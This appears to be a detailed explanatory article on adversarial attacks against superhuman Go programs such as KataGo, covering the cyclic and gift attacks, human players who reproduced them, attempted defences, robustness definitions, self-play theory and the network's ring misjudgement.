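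However, those games came from an early version of the adversary, which had never trained against KataGo using more than 256 visits. The final version sets traps that take more moves to complete. In a sample of its wins over KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in wins over KataGo with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

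A billion visits is roughly a hundred times what programs use in tournaments against each other. Even ten million takes more than an hour a move on a high-end home computer. With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, but the network's evaluations of the ring may stay wrong until the search gets close to the capture. Each extra move before the capture multiplies the number of continuations the search has to examine.

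The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits. Searching more than that didn't help and may have hurt it, so it isn't beating KataGo by calculating further ahead.

The adversary would probably benefit from a better model of its victim, though. Wang and colleagues found five positions in which it had turned a won game into a loss against KataGo at 1 million visits. When they let it simulate a KataGo that used 100 visits, it found the right move in three. A more careful attacker might therefore exceed the win rates in the table with little extra computation.

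### Against people and other programs

Wang, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. The project's page *Human games* cautions that the adversary modeled him as KataGo without search, so it prepared for replies he might never make. The researchers doubt that a better model of him would have helped much, since the adversary's skills transfer poorly even between KataGo checkpoints. The same caveat about modeling applies to the adversary's novice rank on the public Go server.

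The adversary also played two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). It was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its opponent's, and Wang explained that modelling the other programs properly would have taken a lot of engineering.

These rates are low, but a novice should never win such games. Wang calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the best human would be rated among the world's top 250, and both programs are stronger than any human. He also reported that the adversary won using the cyclic attack, so the other programs share the weakness to some extent.

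The adversary's 13 wins in 274 games don't establish how vulnerable the other programs are. It may have lost so often because those programs judge rings better than KataGo does, or because it kept preparing for the wrong replies. A person can adjust to a new opponent during a game, and the team's Go expert, after learning the attack from the adversary's game records, beat Leela Zero without computer help.

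## Can people beat superhuman game programs by exploiting them?

The expert who beat Leela Zero was Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong explainer from early 2023, puts him at about sixth dan amateur in his active years and compares that to an international master in chess. Even top professionals normally lose to the programs he beat.

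### Carrying out the cyclic attack by hand

Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on the online Go server KGS against JBXKata005, a customized KataGo that had no connection with the researchers. It was the strongest bot on the server at the time. He also won after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. A professional with nine free moves would win virtually every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

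He followed the adversary's plan, luring the program into forming a ring around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, he had reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the ring, even though this took it further into the trap. He had surrounded the ring by move 122. By move 210 the ring could no longer escape, and KataGo resigned.

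The attack doesn't require precise play. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had so many gaps that the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones, but it did neither. According to the LessWrong explainer, attackers needn't worry if they count liberties and seem to be losing the race to capture, because the program will often play elsewhere instead of defending.

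Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Tony Wang wrote in the comments on the explainer that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili also appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo despite giving them a nine-stone handicap.

Some commenters disagreed about who deserved the credit. One argued that an expensive training run had found the strategy and people were only carrying it out. The explainer's author replied that chess players prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. A player who can't consult a computer during the game also can't memorize every line of play, so they have to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions, as with any other tactic.

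That seems fair as a judgement of Pelrine's games, but it leaves open whether people could have found the exploit by themselves, since KataGo's users apparently never had. Once the idea was public, online players did find new kinds of ring position, which KataGo's developer added to its training, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

Using the exploit takes much less access to the target and far fewer games than finding it. Pelrine didn't need the target's weights, its network's outputs or many practice games. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open-source program and use it against a closed one.

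### What makes an exploit learnable

An older way to beat a strong program is to find a game it lost and replay the key moves, but this stops working as soon as the program plays something different. Tony Wang wrote that, as far as the team knew, the cyclic attack was the first exploit that didn't repeat specific sequences of moves and still won consistently against top programs that use substantial search. Pelrine had learned a goal and a rough order of steps, so he could adjust when his opponent did something new.

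In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu described taking positions that KataGo misjudged and editing them so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a ring. In many cases KataGo stopped misjudging them, even though the inner group was still surrounded. Whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the inner group made no consistent difference. An attacker therefore has to create a ring, which is easy to see on the board, but has a lot of freedom with everything else.

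It also helps the attacker that the program's network doesn't change between games. A human professional who lost a huge group this way would watch for it in the next game, but a frozen network makes the same misjudgement again. The attacker can also practise against it, as Pelrine needed to do when he attacked later networks.

He first played against a December 2023 version of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for a year. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes his attempts to copy three attacks that new adversaries had learned. One was a cyclic attack with several components that had to work together, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win with it against KataGo at 512 visits. In his win, the final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search for the capture. The adversary he was copying doesn't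 seem to use this trick. KataGo also made the losing move in that position at 4,096 visits.

Another adversary builds a larger, oblong ring. Pelrine found this one much easier to copy and won on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits. The main difficulty was the size of the inner group. If it was too large, KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

These wins show that a person could still exploit the weakness in the later network, but one win in more than 20 attempts is a much lower rate than his 14 out of 15 on KGS.

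The third attack, called the gift attack, relies on a rule against repeating an earlier board position rather than on a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The rule forbids this, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Pelrine could set up the shapes fairly easily and won when KataGo used a single visit. He failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits, although the adversary won 91% of its games at 512.

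The researchers' explanation is that the gift attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to favor the bad move, but not enough to find what follows. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will play those instead, and if there are none, it will probably search the local position further and find the danger. The adversary can apparently control this balance across the whole board better than a person can. In a cyclic attack, the attacker only wants KataGo to search the area around the ring as little as possible, and can make the danger harder to find by setting it up many moves before the capture.

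### Memorized openings

The program Pelrine found easiest to beat was one the same researchers had built on a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. He beat it at 65,536 visits by making sure the groups around the ring had plenty of liberties, so that the program would have to detect the danger early to escape.

Two professionals also played this program. Yilun Yang lost his only game. Ryan Li won his first game by using the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in one corner. The program misplayed it, and Li kept his advantage to the end. He avoided the sequence in the second game at the researchers' request and lost.

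Early versions of KataGo also had trouble with the Flying Dagger, until its developer added positions from the sequence to the training. The transformer program's training didn't include them. An opening like this is easier to patch than the cyclic attack because it starts from a known set of positions. It is also less decisive. Li got a substantial early lead from it but still had to play accurately for the rest of the game, whereas a cyclic attack can overturn an enormous deficit with one capture.

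### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with the help of a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. The match marked ten years since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 on even terms. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would have given him the advantage.

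The time limits also favoured Shin. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. KataGo could still reportedly consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives these results:

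| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Shin resigned | 245 |
| July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The Korea Times reports that Shin had spent months studying KataGo. But he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with a two-stone handicap, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corner stones. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but said it made his past month of preparation useless. He held the lead until move 103, when he tried to split two of KataGo's groups and fell behind. Park's *두 점 깔고도 높았던 AI 장벽…신진서, 카타고와 제1국 불계패* reports that he kept playing for almost half an hour in a losing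 position to study KataGo for the next game.

In the second game, a corner sequence of more than 50 moves settled about a quarter of the board. Yangcheng Evening News identifies it as the Flying Dagger, the same opening that had beaten the transformer program, while International Business Times calls it the "AlphaGo joseki" (a joseki is a standard corner sequence). Both report that Shin chose it to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He then abandoned his plan to avoid fighting, and he cut a large central group in two. In the third game, he concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

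The Flying Dagger, the only sign of a known exploit in the accounts of these games, probably wasn't one here, because KataGo had already trained on positions from the sequence and Shin reportedly wanted to make the board smaller. None of the accounts describes the capture of a ring.

The scores also suggest that Shin won without a cyclic attack. He started the second game about 18 points ahead and won by 4.5, so KataGo gained around 14 points on him. In the third game, it gained about 7. These figures don't measure playing strength exactly, because a player who is ahead may give up points for safety. But a successful cyclic attack usually moves the score by far more than this, and in the attacker's favour. Shin seems to have won because KataGo didn't make up all of his head start.

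He did think KataGo had a weakness. He said it was "too perfect" and didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind. That could be a real disadvantage in handicap games, where the program starts behind and needs its opponent to make mistakes. But his impression came from a few games, and nobody has shown that a player can reliably exploit this weakness.

Comparing Pelrine's win with Shin's match gives some idea of how much the cyclic attack helps. Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won, while Shin, the world's best player, took two stones from KataGo and lost one game in three. The comparison is rough because they faced different versions, and Shin's opponent had presumably trained on ring positions. Even so, Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, won with a handicap eleven stones less favourable.

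Shin said he still couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones, and he didn't think his victory compared with Lee's single win on even terms. Some analysts had suggested before the match that a human might need as many as six stones, and the result makes that look too pessimistic. But three games are too few to establish the right handicap, because a player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about a quarter of the time.

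## Can Go programs be defended against these attacks?

A novice can learn to survive the cyclic attack from one sentence of advice: capture the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. A superhuman program should be able to learn this too. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of teaching programs to withstand the attack. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops an old attack may still fail against an adaptive attack, meaning one developed against the defended system itself.

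Go programs should be easy to defend. The attacker can only make legal moves, and KataGo is far stronger than a player needs to be to detect the threat. In some other fields, a system may have to give up some ordinary performance to resist attacks. The two goals don't conflict in principle in a zero-sum game, because perfect play would also resist every attack.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Every practical Go program has weaknesses, so a useful definition of robustness has to ask for less than perfection. Tseng and colleagues propose three.

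A program is human-robust if it doesn't lose through blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. In the formal test, a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will go chooses when a person takes over from the program, but tells them nothing about what is coming. If the person would consistently and intentionally do much better, the program fails. The observer is needed because a person choosing the moments would have to foresee the program's mistakes, and a person who had watched the whole game would have the benefit of hindsight. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky habits, such as the unnecessary captures beginners sometimes make that happen to ruin a cyclic attack.

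Training-compute robustness measures how much an attack costs. For a policy π and a fraction p:

p-level training-compute robustness of π = the least compute that can train an adversary to win at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against π

The adversary may not use more compute per move than π does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on this quantity. At the 50% level, the victim's own training cost is already an upper limit, because a policy wins half its games against itself. An attack therefore tells us something new only if it costs less than the victim did. (An attacker who can read the weights could copy the victim for nothing, so at this level the measure is useful only for attackers who can't.)

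Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the victim's results improve as it searches more. For comparison, the researchers measured how quickly extra search helps each program beat a copy of itself that uses 512 visits. Every defended program improves more slowly against its strongest adversary than against the copy, and needs more search to win, although an amateur could avoid the adversary's traps almost every time.

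### Training on ring positions

The simplest remedy, which David Wu tried, was to add positions based on the cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Self-play games normally start from an empty board, but from December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's started from these handwritten positions. KataGo then played both sides to the end, so the network could learn from the result which group survived. Adding ring positions that online players found later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

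The original adversary eventually stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues resumed its training against a May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks. This table gives their results, along with the compute for each new round of training, in V100 GPU-days:

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | New training (GPU-days) |
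|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | – | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 293 |

The last column leaves out the compute used to train earlier adversaries. Each adversary in the table started from an earlier cyclic adversary, and counting all the adversaries that led to it raises the total for the May 2024 attack to 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the compute used to train the network it attacked. An attacker starting from nothing would need roughly that full amount, but one who already has an adversary that beats one version of KataGo can adapt it to beat the next with 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of that version's training compute.

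The May 2024 adversary may have taken less compute to train because of its training method, not because KataGo became easier to attack. The researchers trained the December 2023 adversary against a long series of KataGo networks, updating the target as new ones came out, while the May 2024 adversary had a simpler schedule. None of the three adversaries matches the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, so the ring positions did provide some protection.

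They may also have left attackers with fewer options. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and the researchers suspect that it had to specialize because other shapes no longer worked. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%, faster than the original adversary's had after the first patch, but the next adversary built a bigger ring.

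### The gift attack

Training on rings probably wouldn't help against an attack that doesn't use them. To look for such an attack, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of Wang's adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits. The researchers estimate that this network becomes superhuman at 64 visits.

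*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo has an estimated 98% chance of winning. At move 206, it gives away two stones for no reason, which does no harm yet. It keeps doing this in two parts of the board. At move 263, the adversary makes an eye for a dead group at the top, so if KataGo gives away stones there again, the group can live. KataGo does so at move 344, the rule against repeated positions stops it from recapturing, and the group gets its second eye. The same thing happens on the left at move 366, and the adversary goes on to win by 10.5 points.

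KataGo had trained under the repetition rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift would have been pointless without the rule. Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the weakness probably wasn't a side effect of training on rings.

Training the gift adversary took only 6% as much compute as training its victim, but the researchers had to stop it from stalling. At one stage, 59% of its games reached the move limit because it had learned to prolong them with fights over repeated captures. They worried that it was stalling in positions that would count as wins if the game stopped there but would lose if it continued. Counting games that reached the limit as losses reduced their share to 22%, and then penalizing them more than any ordinary loss ended the stalling.

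More search defends better against gift attacks than against ring attacks, and the February 2024 patch also weakened the gift attack. The gift attack matters mainly because it showed that a year of work on one kind of mistake had left a different one in place. The researchers found it as soon as they started an adversary from a different starting point.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu patched KataGo by hand after others had found the attacks. Tseng and colleagues automated this process. They took the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked and trained it against the original cyclic adversary until the network's win rate stopped improving. Then they trained the adversary against the improved network, and kept alternating between the two for nine rounds.

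When it was the victim's turn to train, it played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. This gave it far more practice against attacks than KataGo's official networks get. The method requires no Go expertise, since nobody has to write positions, but it uses games less efficiently because much of each game goes by before the ring appears.

Each victim learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and could also beat all the earlier adversaries. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played terrible Go apart from the trap.

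The last adversary still won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, counting all nine rounds, used 26% as much compute as the victim's. Every adversary in the series used a ring, but they varied its size and position, the stones around it and especially the group inside. The last adversary preferred a very small inner group. This would make little difference to a human defender, because the right response is the same and no harder to find.

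The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against their own victims, but the ninth adversary beat those victims too, even when they searched heavily. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training. A developer who had stopped after one of those rounds could have wrongly concluded that the defence was finally working.

An outside attacker wouldn't have copies of the victim from every round to practise on, so the researchers also trained two adversaries against the final victim alone. One began from the same early version that had produced the gift attack, so it had to find a weakness for itself, and it rediscovered the cyclic attack. This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the victim can capture them on the next move. The victim fills its own ring's last liberty instead of making one of these captures.

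This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. The other adversary, which started from Wang's finished cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed at high visit counts. By contrast, once the original adversary could beat the undefended KataGo at lower visit counts, it quickly learned to beat it at 4,096.

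So the nine rounds helped against attackers who saw only the finished program, if it searched enough. It is hard to tell how much of this came from hiding the intermediate versions, because the last adversary in the series also had about five times as much training compute as the first outside attacker. If hiding them does help, KataGo can't benefit, because the project publishes its networks throughout training.

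Becoming more resistant also made the defended program weaker in ordinary play. The undefended network it had started from won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each. That isn't a huge gap, but the nine rounds were extra training, which would normally make a program stronger. This gives Wu, whose users mostly want good analysis of normal games, a reason to keep the share of ring positions small.

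### Replacing the network

Perhaps the trouble is the type of network. KataGo and the other programs that fall to the cyclic attack all use convolutional networks, or probably do in the case of closed programs. In such a network, each layer computes its output for a point on the board from the points close by, so information about distant stones has to travel through many layers. Wu had suggested that these networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is alive, which then fails on a large ring. (KataGo isn't purely local. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that one of his first improvements was to let a single layer gather information from the whole board.)

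A vision transformer, a network first designed for images, lets every point on the board use information directly from every other point. Tseng and colleagues used one in the program that Pelrine found easiest to beat. They trained it only on its own self-play games so that it couldn't learn bad judgements from a convolutional program. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same compute per move. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's site, it was "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits.

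Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. After more training against the program, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information doesn't have far to travel. The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network, though a much deeper transformer might still do better.

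The transformer experiment is less informative about how much compute an attack needs. The adversary had used more than four times as much compute as this victim, counting everything since Wang and colleagues started training the adversary. The new training alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the victim, which is almost enough compute to train an equal opponent. The ratio is high mostly because the victim's training was short, using less than 2% as much compute as the December 2023 KataGo network. But the program clearly isn't human-robust, because it still loses to traps that an amateur would avoid.

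Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success combining convolutional blocks, which pick out local shapes, with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board. Their network, ResTNet, alternates the two types, and its strength depends on their order. On a 9-by-9 board, the best arrangement of six blocks won 61% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 55% for an all-convolutional network and 40% for an all-transformer one.

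For the full-sized board, they trained two ten-block networks, one mixed and one convolutional, on a million games between strong human players, then tested both on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published. The cyclic attack's measured probability of success was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network also recognized rings more accurately, with an average squared error of 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network.

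Both networks had the same training data, so the improvement probably comes from the design. But the attack in those games was aimed at KataGo, not ResTNet, so the result should be compared with the original adversary's results against other defended programs. Training KataGo on ring positions eventually reduced that adversary's win rate to zero, and the vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to it before the adversary was trained further. Until someone trains an adversary against ResTNet, 24% can't be taken as its worst case. Surprisingly, the experiment also implies that self-play can't be the whole explanation for the weakness, because the convolutional network had learned from human games alone and was still easy to fool.

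### What the defences achieved

Training a Go program to resist a known attack takes much less compute than finding the attack. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims to resist them. But the defender needs examples of attacks to train on, so it has to spend compute on finding them too, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

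The defences made attacks less reliable and sometimes greatly increased the compute they needed when the program searched heavily. They may be good enough for someone whose opponents don't have a copy of the program or can't use hundreds of GPU-days of compute. But none made a program human-robust, and no defended program resisted every form of the cyclic attack, even after training on many of them.

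Wu explained in an interview with Go Magic that there are too many combinations to cover. Whether a ring survives depends on how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, the sizes of their eyes, any fights over repeated captures, and sometimes a third or fourth group. After more training, KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but some combination with a large enough ring will still fool it. People can usually grasp the idea from a few examples. Wu said that nobody knows how to make a neural network do this reliably, and called the underlying problem "still unsolved".

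Tseng and colleagues think a fully robust Go program may still be possible. One route is to find attacks more efficiently, so that the victim can train on many more of them. Another is for the victim to learn more general lessons from each attack. Methods that train against a population of opponents might discover attacks automatically, but the researchers didn't test any.

They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. This could work for a program that runs only on its owner's servers. It wouldn't protect KataGo, because an attacker can download a copy and practise against that fixed version for as long as they like.

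### KataGo in 2026

The May 2024 network wasn't the strongest KataGo network even at the time. A larger design had come out that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not use it because supporting it would have taken extra engineering. KataGo's training site has since added several stronger networks. In the spring of 2026, the strongest network with a reliable rating was a large one that outside contributors released in April.

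These ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks. The site includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but if they all misjudge the same ring, none of them is likely to exploit it. A higher rating therefore isn't evidence of better resistance to the cyclic attack. Shin Jin-seo's match isn't evidence of it either, since he apparently didn't try the attack.

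Later in 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the Go analysis service switched to the strongest of them and now makes "fewer misreads in complicated fights". That improvement may not extend to ring positions. The earlier vision transformer's vulnerability is a reason not to assume that the new design is immune, but that network had no special training on ring positions, and KataGo's transformers may have had plenty. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on any of KataGo's 2026 networks, so their robustness is unknown.

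## Why does self-play leave weaknesses that an adversary can find?

A theorem about fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play, gives a reason to expect self-play to leave no weaknesses. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, two players repeat a game, and in every round each plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a two-player zero-sum game the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues mention this theorem as one reason people might have expected KataGo to be robust.

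### Why the average matters

Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong without the averaging. If a learner trains only against its latest version, and that version plays rock, the learner switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again, and so on forever. Each new version beats the previous one but loses every round to the next.

In fictitious play, the learner responds to the whole history instead. Suppose both players start with rock and keep their current move when two moves are equally good. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and so on, with each further run three rounds longer than the last. The table gives the totals at the end of each run and the exploitability of a player who mixes the three moves in those proportions.

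| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 0.13 |

The moves never stop cycling, but their average slowly approaches a third of each, taking about 6,700 rounds to bring exploitability below 0.01. The theorem's guarantee applies only to a player who uses the average, so someone who copies the latest move in the sequence remains just as exploitable as before.

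### What the guarantee requires

The classical proofs that fictitious play converges assume that the game is zero-sum. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) cites Lloyd Shapley's example of a non-zero-sum game, with only three actions per player, in which fictitious play never converges. The proofs also assume that the players know all the payoffs, so that they can calculate exact best responses.

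The theorem gives no useful guarantee of speed. Robinson's argument implies that exploitability falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where t is the number of rounds and m and n are the numbers of actions. With ten actions each, halving that bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate was t^(−1/2), which would mean that halving exploitability takes only four times as many rounds. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), researchers have confirmed this rate for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. But Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a ten-action game in which halving exploitability takes eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, built a family of games, starting from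 rock-paper-scissors, with rates of t^(−1/k) for any whole number k from 2 upwards. For k = 10, the game has 116 actions per player and halving exploitability takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

To put Go in this form, we would have to treat each "action" as a complete plan covering every position that might arise, and there are far too many such plans to list. Researchers have adapted fictitious play to games with a sequence of moves, which avoids listing the plans. But an exact best response still has to include a good reply to any sequence of moves the opponent might play.

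KataGo's training differs from the ideal in several ways. Each update moves the network only a little towards the choices of a limited search, so the network is never an exact best response. People download a single network trained on a window of recent games, not an average of all earlier policies. The network also learns only from positions that come up in its games.

The missing average may matter least. Murphy notes that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games of perfect information, where nothing is hidden from either player, but can cycle in games like poker. Go has perfect information, so a perfect player never needs to randomize. But the convergence result, too, is about an ideal learner, which would have to evaluate every position that matters correctly.

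### Do strategies in Go go round in circles?

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play relies on the assumption that if each version beats the previous one, it also beats all earlier versions. This assumption fails in non-transitive games, where a learner can beat its previous version at every step without becoming stronger overall.

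Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that this should matter less as players get stronger. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents general skill and width represents how much players of similar skill can differ in whom they beat. The top is wide at fairly low skill levels, where one style of play may counter another, and narrows to a point among the strongest strategies, where skill determines the winner in nearly every case.

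If KataGo is near the point of the spinning top, it should be part of very few rock-paper-scissors cycles. The cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, is hard to reconcile with that. One could still defend the theory by saying that KataGo is much further from perfect play than its rating against humans suggests. The top has to narrow to a point eventually, because a perfect player loses to nobody. This defence may well be right, but a superhuman rating would then no longer be evidence of robustness, which was the theory's practical benefit.

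The existence of a loop doesn't explain why training failed to remove it. One possible explanation is that KataGo learned to handle rings, then forgot how when its opponents stopped making them, but there is little sign of this. In the nine-round experiment in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the defended program could beat all the earlier adversaries but still lost to the next one. However, its training window was long enough to include games from every previous round, and a shorter window might have produced forgetting.

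The adversaries do seem to lose old skills. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against the May 2023 network, its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. So attacks can be specific to one version of KataGo, as we would expect from the non-transitive account. But both adversaries used rings, and KataGo seems to have had trouble with rings all along.

### Copies of KataGo rarely test each other's rings

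A ring attack takes more than a hundred moves to set up and gives away most of the board, so a player would choose it only if its network predicted that the ring would be captured. In self-play, the attacker and defender use the same network. If that network wrongly rates the ring as safe, it also rates the attack as hopeless. Some randomness in the choice of moves won't produce such a long plan.

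When a ring does appear, the result may even reinforce the mistake. If the opponent never presses the attack, the ring survives, and the network gets another example of a safe ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* similarly suggests that playing only against an equal with the same way of reasoning discourages exploration and leaves the program stuck.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. He says a notable case comes up in professional play only every few years and tends to make the Go news. When he added ring positions to a fraction of a percent of KataGo's training games, its evaluations of many such positions changed greatly within two months. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won only 5.9% of games against a 60-block network that used no search, and none of 400 games when the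 network did search. Wang and colleagues also compared three sizes of KataGo network and found that they improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data. One would expect all this if the network mainly lacked examples.

The evidence is even clearer for the pass attack. The adversary's network was far smaller than KataGo's, but it had trained on the positions that KataGo misjudged, and it evaluated them almost perfectly.

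A shortage of training examples can also cause mistakes in common shapes. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a shape that appears regularly in ordinary games. The rule against repeating a position almost never matters there, and Wu found that the network's raw outputs stayed the same when he changed the version of the rule. KataGo had trained on the shape and the rule many times, but apparently not on enough cases where the combination decided the game.

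But more examples have not fully fixed the weakness. The nine-round program had plenty of practice against rings, and a new arrangement of stones still beat it. Ordinary fights between large groups also vary enormously, yet KataGo handles most of them well without having seen each one. Something seems to stop it from applying what it learned from those fights to rings, or from generalizing from one ring to the next.

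### How a network might misjudge a ring

Wu thinks the network has learned a method of judging groups that works on almost every shape except a ring. A convolutional network works in small local steps, so it could estimate a large group's safety simply by passing a running count of liberties along the stones in each direction.

In a straight chain of four stones with one liberty beside each, a running count of liberties passes west along the chain as 1, 2, 3, 4, and another passes east. Any stone can add the counts arriving from its two sides to its own liberty and get the correct total of four. The method also works on a group with branches, because every branch has an end.

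A ring has no end, so the count can keep going round it. Suppose the ring has 20 stones, again with one liberty each. After 20 steps, the count has gone all the way round and reached 20. If nothing stops it, it will reach 40 after 40 steps, although the ring still has only 20 liberties. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. That method is more complicated, and a network that almost never encounters a large ring gains very little by learning it. The tiny rings around an eye cause no trouble, since they are very common and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

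The count may be of something other than liberties. KataGo's input already includes liberty counts computed by ordinary code. Its developer added them because earlier programs sometimes failed to detect that a large group was about to be captured. But a group's safety also depends on its eyes and on how many liberties it can gain or lose in a fight. Wu has described the same mistake with eyes, and said he was more than 70% confident that the general idea was right, even if the details were wrong.

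KataGo's evaluations of nearly identical positions fit the idea. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that were almost the same, except that only one contained a complete ring. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but did not change the best move, the number of liberties or which groups were alive. The score changed by at most a point, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

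The researchers then looked for the layer where the network's activations began to diverge. The network has about 40 convolutional layers, and each layer they examined has 256 channels, which are grids with one number for each point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels had different values across the entire board when the ring was complete than when it was incomplete. No earlier layer showed a comparable difference.

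They repeated the comparison in several ways:

- A position built by hand and one from a real game showed the difference in the same channels.
- In a position where the ring was already alive, the difference was visible but fainter.
- When the ring was broken in both positions, so that the edit had nothing to do with completing it, these channels showed nothing unusual.
- On the same ring position, the 2022 network and a later one that had trained on rings also differed most clearly in these channels.

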